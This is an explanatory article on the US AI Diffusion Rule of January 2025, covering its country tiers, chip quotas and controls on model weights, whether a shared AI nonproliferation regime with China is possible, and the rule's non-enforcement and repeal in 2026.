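# The US AI Diffusion Rule and the prospect of an AI nonproliferation regime shared with China

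## Export controls, AI chips and the idea of nonproliferation

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued a rule that sorted every country into one of three tiers for access to advanced AI chips. China was in the tier that BIS meant to deny access. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally repealed most of the rule on 19 November 2026.

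BIS published the rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It sorted countries into three tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations), including China, Russia and Iran. Tier 2 was everyone else. The rule also placed export controls for the first time on the weights of the most advanced AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

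If the United States and China ever agree to limit the spread of the most powerful AI, they will negotiate with this history behind them. It is unclear whether a hierarchy built to deny China advanced AI chips could become a regime that China helps to run, or at least coexist with one. To help run it, China would have to write the rules jointly with the United States, accept the same duties and hold the same rights to inspect and enforce. Whether this is possible depends largely on what the existing controls can do, legally and physically.

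### How a US export licence works

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, described the legal authority for export controls in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate exports, mostly through the Commerce Department. The department keeps a Commerce Control List of the items it regulates, and it can require a licence to export them, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a country. Entry 3A090 on that list covers advanced AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them.

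An exporter first identifies the control list entry that covers its product. It then checks whether that entry requires a licence for the destination, and whether the buyer or use triggers a separate requirement. Some shipments fall under a licence exception, a standing permission with conditions attached. For the rest, the exporter must apply to BIS, which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an applicant seeking to export chips had to attach a purchase order and calculate the shipment's total computing power, and the licence was generally valid for one year.

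A presumption gives officials a default answer to a licence application. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse; under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it. Case-by-case review has no default. A "policy of denial" is stricter than a presumption of denial, and the law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), takes it to mean simply that the answer is no.

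Much of the effect of a presumption of denial comes from discouraging companies from applying for licences at all. In January 2026, BIS moved exports to China of the Nvidia H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It estimated in the Federal Register (2026) that the change would bring in 100 more applications a year, because companies are likelier to apply when the outcome is open. This is a rough figure produced for a paperwork estimate, and it does not show how many licences officials would grant. The new default applied only to chips going to China or Macau. A Chinese company that wanted the same chips for a data centre it owned in a third country still faced the presumption of denial. BIS made the change without prior public comment, and it took effect on the day of publication. A later administration could reverse it just as fast, so the change gives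 Chinese buyers an opportunity to obtain the chips but no entitlement to them.

Licences also give Washington bargaining power. After 2023 the United Arab Emirates needed them to get advanced chips. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) describes how, after months of negotiation, the Emirati company G42 got its chips by selling its stakes in Chinese firms, removing its Huawei equipment and taking Microsoft as a partner. The Biden administration valued the result but thought the process far too slow to repeat country by country, which is a large part of why it wrote a general rule.

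### Reaching a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make the advanced ones. The US government claims authority over the sale of such a chip from Taiwan to Shanghai through the foreign direct product rule, even though the chip never enters the United States and would not ordinarily count as a US export.

The claim depends on how the item was made, and on where it is going and whether the seller knows that. A foreign-made chip meets the first condition if it is the direct product of specified US software or technology, or if it comes from a plant whose equipment is itself the direct product of such technology. Advanced chip factories rely on American tools and design software, so in practice their output qualifies. Before 2025, the destination condition for advanced chips covered a list of destinations of concern. The AI Diffusion Rule replaced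 that list with "worldwide".

A seller under US jurisdiction has to find the entry, check the destination and the buyer, and look for an exception, just as an exporter in Texas would. The sale may not need a licence, but jurisdiction lets the US government regulate goods that no American company ships. The November 2026 repeal removed the tiers, but the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that it left the worldwide scope for chips in place.

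BIS had applied the same reasoning to AI models. It treated the chips in a foreign data centre as a "major component" of a plant, and the weights of a model trained there as the plant's product. If a company in Brazil had trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips, the weights would have been subject to US export law, even if no American was involved in the training. The repeal removed the control-list entry for weights.

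### The controls on China before 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule added to controls that already kept advanced AI chips from China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send China advanced chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment, and restricted items bound for Chinese supercomputers. BIS argued that China would use the chips for weapons design, military decision-making and mass surveillance. In October 2023, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the control entry for chips and extended the controls to other countries of concern. It also applied them according to where a company's ultimate parent was based, so subsidiaries of Chinese firms needed a licence wherever they were. BIS issued clarifications in April 2024, and in October 2024 it created a way for data centres outside the embargoed countries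 to get advance approval as "validated end users". In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work at full speed, and on more chipmaking equipment and software. Throughout, BIS held that even small quantities of advanced chips were dangerous in the hands of Chinese military or intelligence services. The AI Diffusion Rule left the treatment of China unchanged and addressed BIS's separate concern about large quantities of chips everywhere else.

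### Measuring a chip

To limit computing power, officials need a unit for it. Theirs is total processing performance (TPP), which a technical note to entry 3A090 defines as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The formula doubles this rate because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations: multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. Manufacturers usually advertise the doubled figure as "operations per second", so it only needs to be multiplied by bit length.

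Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI models, performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying that by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of about 15,800. At 16 bits, according to the technical reference page *peak FLOPS*, the H100's 528 matrix units each perform 1,024 operations per clock cycle, at 1.83 billion cycles per second. That comes to about 989 trillion operations per second, and multiplying by 16 also gives about 15,800. The formula includes bit length so that a chip gets about the same score when it works with numbers half as long and can handle about twice as many.

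The formula uses a chip's "dense" operations per second. In describing the H100's architecture, Nvidia advertises a billion billion "sparse" 8-bit operations per second from 256 of the chips, or about 3,900 trillion each. Sparse figures include arithmetic that the chip skips and are double the dense ones, so using the advertised number in the formula would give an H100 twice its regulatory value.

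Entry 3A090 covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100 has more than three times that. A lower threshold of 1,600 applies to chips with a high "performance density", which is TPP divided by chip area. This covers small chips that a buyer could combine. Regulators can also use TPP to set quotas. The AI Diffusion Rule allowed a typical Tier 2 country 790 million TPP, equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s. But TPP measures only arithmetic performance, and a chip with fast memory can be far more useful than another with the same TPP. BIS therefore capped both TPP, at 21,000, and memory bandwidth, at 6,500 gigabytes per second, when it relaxed its policy on the H200.

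### Why weights are harder to hold than chips

AI chips are physical goods that someone has to make, ship, house and power, and very few companies can make the best ones. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared the supply chain with the nuclear one: each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (a club of exporting states) has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Training a leading model also takes thousands of chips running for months. A government that controls those few suppliers can count what leaves the factory and block sales to particular buyers.

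Model weights are stored as a file, so anyone who copies them has the whole model, and the original owner may not notice. BIS reasoned that a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything the model can do, and that nobody could then stop the copies from spreading. It therefore set a presumption of denial for sending the most advanced closed weights, those of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to recipients outside Tier 1. One leak permanently defeats the control on a given model's weights, while chip controls can survive some leakage because each smuggled batch contains a limited number of chips and smugglers must start again to get more.

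Chips are still not easy to police. BIS cited reports of Chinese companies buying them through subsidiaries in countries that needed no licence. Customers can also rent chips over the internet without possessing them, and BIS (2026) gave this remote access as the reason for the new rule it issued in November 2026. Belfield says his proposals would lose much of their force if more computing power stopped bringing better models, or if better algorithms or training spread over many sites let developers do without huge clusters. A regime built on chips therefore risks failing if the computing needed for dangerous models does not stay large and visible, and China would share that risk if it joined one.

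### What the nuclear treaty exchanges

"Nonproliferation" comes from nuclear policy, and the standard model is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state and cannot change that status by building a bomb later.

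Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the non-nuclear states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency to show that they are not diverting civilian material to weapons. The nuclear states promise not to transfer weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear state make them. They also agree to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline, and non-nuclear states have complained about the slow pace for decades. All members keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and those able to share it agree to do so.

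China's history with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty makes it an awkward case for applying the same model to AI. China tested its first bomb in 1964, denounced the treaty for years as discriminatory, and joined in 1992. It has therefore joined an unequal regime that it had no part in writing, but it did so as a recognized nuclear-weapon state and kept its arsenal. The AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, put China in the lowest tier for access to AI chips.

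The rule also had no equivalent of the exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States wrote it alone, under domestic law. Tier 2 came closest to the position of the non-nuclear states, since companies there could get more chips by accepting security conditions. Tier 3 countries made no commitments and received none, and the rule did not oblige the United States to restrain its own AI development. Under Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", which he presents as a Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI chips, a state could import advanced chips if an international agency had certified its domestic regulation of frontier AI. In principle China could meet a condition like that, whereas leaving Tier 3 required no longer being under a US arms embargo, which China could not have achieved by regulating its AI industry.

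### Acquiring and supplying

A "proliferator" can be a state that acquires a restricted technology or a state that supplies it to others. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has separate articles for the two, but people often conflate them when arguing about China and AI.

American officials have worried about China both as an acquirer and as a supplier of AI chips. Carnegie reports their concern that Chinese institutions were renting chips from cloud services abroad, or building data centres under shell companies in countries that could still import chips. They also feared that Tier 2 countries, put off by American conditions, would turn to Huawei. The Biden administration judged this unlikely in the near term. As of January 2025, Huawei did not appear to have built any data centre outside China with its own advanced AI chips, and China was still smuggling and stockpiling Western ones for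 use at home. Carnegie added that the American advantage might erode as Chinese production grew.

Washington can try to prevent the acquisition of AI chips by itself, or with the few allies whose companies make the chips and the machines that produce them. Withholding equipment may also limit supply from China by slowing Chinese chipmaking, but once Chinese firms have chips to spare, the Chinese government is best placed to stop them from selling. This is the practical case for including China in a nonproliferation regime, and it gets stronger as China has more chips to sell.

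A developer can supply an AI model without selling anything, by publishing its weights. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights, as well as any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best published model. This second exemption applied regardless of who had published that model, so a Chinese laboratory could have raised the threshold for American controls on weights by releasing a strong enough one.

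## How the January 2025 rule sorted countries, companies and models

The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send an advanced AI chip to any country, including Canada and Japan. BIS waived or eased that requirement for most buyers, depending on where the buyer was and where its parent company was based. It applied a similar test to the weights of the most powerful AI models, but the result was stricter for most of the world.

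### The three groups of countries

The tier numbers are shorthand, and sources use different ones. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) calls the prohibited countries "Group 2". The regulation's operative text, archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), contains one list of favoured destinations, a reference to an older list of embargoed ones, and provisions for everywhere else.

Twelve of the 18 partners in Tier 1 were European: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS gave two criteria for choosing them. The government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and local conditions had to encourage firms to use AI in ways that served interests shared by the United States and its allies.

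Being a US ally did not guarantee a country a place in Tier 1. Poland and Portugal, which belong to both NATO and the European Union, were in Tier 2. So were Israel and Singapore, as Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) points out, along with countries that US officials consider likely routes for evasion. The law firm attributes these placements to Washington's view that none of these governments had yet adopted chip controls like those of Tier 1 countries.

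Tier 3 covered Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5. Mayer Brown counts 23 countries in that group, but law firms disagree about a few of them. Perkins Coie includes Nicaragua but not Burma or Cyprus, while Gibson Dunn does the reverse. Every version includes China, and US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. Because BIS used an existing list, a change in arms-embargo policy unrelated to AI could move a country into or out of Tier 3.

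Every other country was in Tier 2. BIS also created a list for Tier 2 governments that had given the United States assurances about protecting chips. Those on the list would get a larger quota, but it was empty when BIS published the rule.

### One order, four buyers

Suppose a seller has an order for 1,000 Nvidia H100s. At about 15,800 TPP each, the order comes to 15.8 million TPP.

If the buyer is a German carmaker, the seller needs no licence because it can use an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, which has no limit on quantity. The seller tells the carmaker which control-list entry covers the chips and, before the first shipment, obtains a one-time signed certification in which the carmaker promises not to pass the chips to any company located or based outside Tier 1, or rent them to such a company for training a model above the threshold at which the rule controls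 model weights. The seller must send the certification to BIS only if the carmaker's purchases reach 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. On 16 January 2025 BIS added a condition about who had designed the chip. Perkins Coie explains that BIS wanted to limit the exception to designers who could be trusted to describe their chips accurately to the factories making them.

An Indian bank could get the same 1,000 chips without a licence under a different exception, Low Processing Performance, which covers small orders. It allows each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, which Perkins Coie puts at roughly 1,700 high-end chips. The seller must ship directly to the bank, not through a distributor, and obtain the bank's statement that it has not used up its allowance. The seller must also notify BIS beforehand, because the order exceeds 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s). The limit applies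 to the ultimate parent company, so a conglomerate could not get a larger allowance by ordering through subsidiaries.

If the bank ordered another 1,000 H100s that year, it would pass the ceiling and the seller would need a licence. Officials would presume approval while India had room left in its national quota, and apply a policy of denial once it had none.

The seller could use neither exception for a buyer in Shanghai. It would have to apply for a licence and face a presumption of denial, whether the order was for 1,000 chips or one. BIS kept an existing channel to China for some less sensitive chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres, such as powerful gaming processors. Sellers could ship these if they notified BIS at least 25 days ahead and BIS did not object. BIS expected its revised procedure to clear more of these notifications at the first review. The H100 did not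 qualify because it is a data centre chip.

The fourth buyer is a cloud company in Frankfurt whose parent is in Shenzhen. The seller has to apply for a licence, even though the chips would stay in Germany. The Tier 1 exception excludes any company whose ultimate parent is based outside Tier 1, and the small-order exception excludes any company with a parent in Tier 3. A German-owned competitor could buy the same chips without a licence.

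One paragraph of the regulation sets a presumption of denial for any company with a Tier 3 parent, wherever the company is, and the next sets a presumption of approval for shipments to Tier 1 destinations. Both apply to shipments to a Chinese-owned firm in Frankfurt. Mayer Brown treats the headquarters as decisive, while Perkins Coie repeats both presumptions without saying which prevails. Mayer Brown's reading fits the rule's purpose better, since BIS wrote the worldwide licence requirement partly to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through foreign subsidiaries.

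The headquarters test also affected companies from Tier 2, though much less. An Indian-owned firm in Frankfurt could not use the Tier 1 exception, but it could still use the small-order exception. For larger orders, it could apply for a licence without a presumption of denial.

### How many chips a Tier 2 country could get

A Tier 2 country's quota was 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. If its government gave assurances that it would protect the chips in line with US security interests, BIS could raise the quota by up to 100%, to about 100,000. Other routes had their own ceilings:

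| Route into a Tier 2 country | Ceiling | In H100s | Counts against the country's quota? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | about 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country, 2025 to 2027 | about 50,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary licences, with government assurances | up to 1.58 billion TPP per country, 2025 to 2027 | about 100,000 | Yes |
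| National validated end user | 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | about 40,000, rising to about 320,000 | No |
| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's total computing power in any one Tier 2 country | 70,000 for a company with one million | No |

ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that the rule set the same quota for every country. India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same quota as Malta, with about half a million. The quota also stayed fixed for three years while chips improved. Because BIS counted computing power rather than chips, a new chip with twice the TPP of an H100 used up twice as much of the quota.

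The quota capped the number of chips a country could accumulate. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count, and BIS stopped counting chips that broke, moved elsewhere or went missing. This is a reasonable way to measure an installed base, but it meant that a chip lost to smugglers would make room for another under the quota.

The quota also did not cap a country's total. The press release for the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), confirms that small orders did not count against it. Ten unrelated companies that each bought 1,700 H100s a year for three years would have ended up with 51,000 between them, slightly more than the national quota, without needing a licence. The limits mainly served to stop a single unvetted buyer from assembling a very large cluster, which fits BIS's stated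 concern about the clusters that train the most advanced models.

A separate exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, covered private companies outside Tier 3 that developed, made or stored chips. A factory in Malaysia could receive H100s to build into servers without using any of Malaysia's quota if the factory had no Tier 3 parent and the servers were for customers outside Tier 3. The factory could not use the chips to train AI models.

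### Approved data centre companies

Companies that wanted more chips than ordinary licences allowed could apply to become validated end users. BIS vets a company once, and suppliers can then ship chips to its approved data centres without a licence for each shipment. The AI Diffusion Rule split the October 2024 data centre scheme into two kinds of approval. Under both, if one company owned the chips and another operated them, each needed approval.

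Only companies based in Tier 1 were eligible for universal approval. A single approval let a company build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3, as long as it gave BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new one. BIS promised to decide complete applications within 30 days where appropriate.

National approval was open to companies based anywhere outside Tier 3. It covered one country at a time, and each company's ceiling in each country rose every quarter until 2027. An Indian cloud company with approval at home could have reached about 320,000 H100s by 2027, more than six times India's quota for ordinary licences, and several companies could each have done so at the same time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a page of questions and answers, confirms that once a company was approved, its further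 purchases would stop counting against the national quota. BIS said it intended the small quotas to push companies towards approval, which came with security conditions.

BIS set the national ceilings about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it thought the most advanced models would need. It wanted time to study the risks of each generation and develop protections before clusters and weights at that level spread around the world. The rule was designed to delay Tier 2 companies. Approved ones could have built in 2026 roughly what the leading developers had needed in 2025.

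Approval of a national validated end user also depended on the host government. Under the rule's main text, Washington might seek assurances from that government before approving a company, but the detailed guidelines required an arrangement between the two governments. If either government withdrew, BIS could revoke the company's status. An Indian company that had met every security requirement could therefore lose its access because of a diplomatic dispute.

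### Where an American company could put a million chips

A company approved as a universal validated end user could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7% in any single country outside Tier 1. A company based in the United States also had to keep at least 50% of the total in the country. The total included the computing power of the company's parent companies and subsidiaries.

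An American company that owns the equivalent of one million H100s must keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It may put up to 250,000 in Tier 2 countries, with at most 70,000 in any one of them, so using the whole allowance would take at least four countries. If the company keeps exactly half its chips at home, it could place 250,000 in Tier 1 partners such as Japan or Norway after using its full Tier 2 allowance, or 500,000 if it puts nothing in Tier 2.

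Because the limits were percentages, a company could put more chips in a Tier 2 country by adding chips elsewhere. To place 100,000 in the United Arab Emirates, it would need about 1.43 million in total. That gave American companies a reason to keep building in the United States, and Gibson Dunn compared the limits to Washington's efforts to bring chip factories home. The firm found no precedent for such a requirement in US export regulations.

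A Japanese company with universal approval had to stay within the 25% and 7% limits, but it did not have to keep half its chips in Japan and could have put all of them in the United States.

### Weights trained with more than 10²⁶ operations

BIS used the amount of computing in training as a proxy for an AI model's capability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. The new control covered the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Perkins Coie, this threshold was roughly double the computing used to train the most advanced models in January 2025, so it did not affect existing models.

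The regulation contains a worked example of how to count operations. Passing one piece of training data forward through a layer with N weights takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations. Working backwards to determine how each weight should change takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes:

operations = 6 × N × D

By this formula, a model with one trillion weights would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

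Developers can also train a model on text written by another model, which may let them reach a given level of ability with less training. To account for this, BIS required developers to add the operations spent generating that data to the new model's total if more than 10% of its training used unpublished data from a single other model. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, developers had to add the operations used to train it too. A company that spent 4 × 10²⁵ operations training a new model, mostly on unpublished output from a closed model that had taken 8 × 10²⁵ to train, would have a total of at least 1.2 × 10²⁶ and would need a licence to export the weights.

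An H100 performs just under 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at its peak. If a training run achieves 40% of that, which is a plausible rate, the 1,700 H100s allowed under the small-order exception would take nearly five years to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the exception was of little use for training at this scale. A country's whole quota of 50,000 would take about two months, if one developer could gather the chips into one cluster. Validated end users had to agree not to train a model above the threshold outside Tier 1 without permission. Buyers with ordinary licences were bound only by the conditions that BIS chose to attach.

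Exporting controlled weights required a licence for every destination. BIS largely removed this requirement for companies based in Tier 1 through the same exception that covered chips, and it presumed approval for any licences they still needed. It presumed denial for any recipient whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, was outside Tier 1. This policy made no distinction between Tier 2 and Tier 3, and Gibson Dunn's table of review policies shows "Presumption of Denial" for both.

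An Indian company and a Chinese company applying for the same weights would thus have faced the same default. For chips, however, the Indian company could buy 1,700 H100s a year without a licence and apply for more under a presumption of approval, while the Chinese company faced a presumption of denial for a single chip. BIS justified treating weights more strictly by the damage that even one diversion could do. That reasoning applies to a leak from any country, including one friendly to the United States.

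The rule let an American company store its own controlled weights in India without a licence if the data centre met the security requirements, but it did not allow this in China. Indian companies were still presumptively barred from receiving such weights.

US export law ordinarily treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as a "deemed export" to that person's country. BIS exempted permanent regular employees of companies based in Tier 1. A Chinese engineer on the permanent staff of an American laboratory could therefore work with controlled weights without a licence, although a company in Beijing could not receive them. For weights, the location of the employer's headquarters mattered more than the file's location or the nationality of the person handling it.

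BIS placed no new restrictions on using models through applications or programming interfaces, where the weights stay on the developer's servers and the customer receives only the output. The exemption for published weights also covered closed models built on them, unless the additional training exceeded both 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and a quarter of a benchmark that BIS tied to the best published model.

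Cloud computing was a harder problem, because a foreign company could train a model on rented chips in the United States and then download the weights. BIS warned American cloud providers about customers with parent companies outside Tier 1. A provider that trained a controlled model for such a customer was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export it. If the weights later left the country without a licence, the provider might have aided a violation.

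### What approved companies had to do

The rule set out the conditions for validated end users in 19 numbered paragraphs. The main technical requirement was to follow security controls consistent with FedRAMP High, the standard the US government uses for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. Server areas could not have windows. Each site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Sites also needed mechanisms to detect tampering with the chips. Companies had until January 2026 to meet the requirements for baseline security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting.

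BIS added rules for controlled weights. Companies had to store them on dedicated devices that held no other organisation's data, and limit how fast information could leave through any connection to the weights. If someone could extract the whole model through a connection in six months or less, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow, closely reviewed interface. For a model with one trillion one-byte weights, six months corresponds to about 63 kilobytes per second. This is slower than an ordinary internet connection, so a data centre would have had to design its systems around the limit.

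Companies had to report twice a year what chips they held and where. National validated end users also had to list their current customers. Companies had to keep records available for five years, and BIS could inspect the records on site. Applicants for national approval had to explain how they would verify that chips had not left the country, and BIS suggested measuring how long signals take to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds of a request must come from a machine no more than about 200 kilometres away, but the method cannot locate a chip that has stopped replying.

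Many of the other conditions concerned China, usually through references to Tier 3. A validated end user could have no ties to Chinese military or intelligence bodies, including through joint research. It had to stop depending on Chinese companies for advanced AI chips and certain networking equipment, and report joint ventures with Chinese companies and all but very small Chinese shareholdings. Even if it was not an American company, it had to follow American restrictions on investing in China. It could not give unescorted access to the data centre to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services, and it had to do extra vetting of former employees of Chinese companies.

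A cloud company in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates that wanted 300,000 American chips would therefore have had to give up Huawei's chips. Gibson Dunn expected these requirements to draw Tier 2 countries towards American technical standards and the American position on China. The conditions did not prevent a company from deliberately publishing a model's weights, which BIS exempted.

### Whether the rule made China a "proliferator"

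The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the chip ceilings for national validated end users by citing the risks from the "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models and largest clusters. It repeated the phrase in its FAQ. In both places the phrase describes the spread of a technology, most of it American, and does not accuse any country of spreading it. BIS also warned that sending advanced models to any foreign destination, even an ally with strong export controls, increased the risk of theft or diversion. If "proliferator" means a supplier, the label fits American chip sellers and AI developers better than it fits China, since BIS wanted to slow their exports.

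The rule treated China as a buyer to be refused, or in nonproliferation terms, a would-be acquirer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the Tier 3 countries "countries of concern" and aimed to reduce the risk that they would obtain the most advanced models. Its evidence against Chinese companies concerned their purchases through foreign subsidiaries. In the BIS press release, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, also spoke of circumvention by countries of concern. BIS treated Tier 2 as a possible route to China, so it subjected Tier 2 buyers to quotas, security checks and questions about their Chinese partners.

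No provision was written to control what China supplies to other countries. The rule set no quota on China's exports and did not require China to vet its customers or report its sales. Two provisions came close to such a control. The ban on Chinese chips in approved data centres would have reduced demand for Huawei's products, but it bound only buyers that wanted American approval. Under the foreign direct product rule for weights, a Chinese laboratory that trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips would on paper have needed an American licence to send the weights to Brazil. But BIS based this requirement on the American technology in the chips and would have applied it to a French laboratory too. Gibson Dunn doubted that foreign developers would know about the requirement or comply with it.

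Chinese developers could also have avoided the control on model weights by publishing theirs, since the exemption for published weights applied regardless of the developer's nationality. BIS judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks.

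## From non-enforcement in May 2025 to repeal in November 2026

In May 2025, BIS told its staff not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and promised to repeal it later. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of federal rules in force, for another 18 months. Throughout that time, BIS maintained that companies with Chinese parents still needed a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world. Many accounts nevertheless date the rule's end to May 2025. For example, the law firm Akin Gump titled its client note *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

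### The announcement of May 2025

The rule took legal effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, BIS announced in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), that Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had instructed enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS planned to publish a regulation "formalizing the rescission" and to issue a replacement later.

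BIS's reasons were that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies, and that they would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

The chip industry had already made the first complaint in April 2025, when its American trade association, SIA (2025), objected to a worldwide licensing regime with country quotas that covered mainstream products, including consumer ones, regardless of the size of the buyer's planned cluster. SIA's members had a commercial interest because they sell chips, and BIS offered no figures of its own for the harm to innovation. The diplomatic complaint is easier to check, since Tier 2 included NATO members such as Poland.

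Neither reason concerned China. Kessler promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries. On the same day, BIS issued guidance on Huawei's chips and warned companies about letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese AI models. The two administrations disagreed about how to treat the middle-tier countries, but both wanted to keep China under the tightest restrictions.

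BIS was slow to replace the rule. In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, it planned to rescind "portions" of the rule and write a more streamlined framework. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rulemaking. The business news outlet PYMNTS (2026) reported that the withdrawn text would have required US approval for exports of advanced AI chips worldwide. If so, the administration had drafted its own worldwide licence requirement while refusing to enforce the existing one.

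### Why the order not to enforce was itself a rule

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked GAO whether BIS should have sent its announcement to Congress. BIS had not submitted it to Congress or GAO. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must submit each new rule to both houses and to the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to strike the rule down.

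GAO answered on 12 May 2026, and it took the planned repeal and the order to staff separately.

GAO agreed with the Commerce Department that the planned repeal was not yet a final action for Congress to review. The department had published two versions of its press release, writing in one that it had "announced" a rescission and in the other that it had "initiated" one. It told GAO that the second was accurate because it had begun the process but had not yet taken the steps needed to finish it.

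GAO found that the Act did, by contrast, cover the order to staff, because the order applied generally, had future effect and set policy. The department replied that the order was not final either, because it only told the public how officials would use their discretion. GAO answered that a preliminary step, such as a draft open for comment, is part of some process. The department could not point to one, and its enforcement staff already had their instructions.

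The Act exempts internal procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders, but the department could not easily claim this exemption because it had told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

GAO also had to explain why it had reached the opposite conclusion in an earlier case. For 12 months after student loan payments resumed, the Department of Education did not report borrowers who missed payments. GAO had held that this policy was exempt because borrowers still owed the money and interest kept accruing. Exporters in 2025 also still had to apply to BIS for a licence, at least on paper, so the two cases are more alike than they first appear. GAO distinguished them by the scope of the relief, since the loan policy was temporary and changed only when penalties would apply, whereas the Commerce Department was acting as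 though the rule no longer existed.

The decision did not restore enforcement, which GAO has no power to order. Warren had the text printed in the Congressional Record (2026) six days later. The law firm Pillsbury explained that Congress could next pass a resolution nullifying the non-enforcement order, which would also bar BIS from issuing substantially the same order again. The resolution would have needed the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

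### What exporters were supposed to do

Suppose a distributor shipped 5,000 H100s to a Polish company in June 2025 without a licence. The regulation still required one, because the order was well above the limit for the small-order exception, but BIS had announced that it would not enforce that requirement.

Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to bring an export control case. A later administration could in theory have pursued the distributor until June 2030. General Prohibition 10 also forbids companies to sell, service or otherwise deal with an item they know was exported in violation of the rules, so a firm that repaired the Polish servers might also have been at risk. Pillsbury thought companies could argue that they had relied on BIS's announcement, but it still advised exporters to check their transactions against the rule. BIS never enforced the rule against anyone,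 but a company's lawyers could not have been sure of that in advance.

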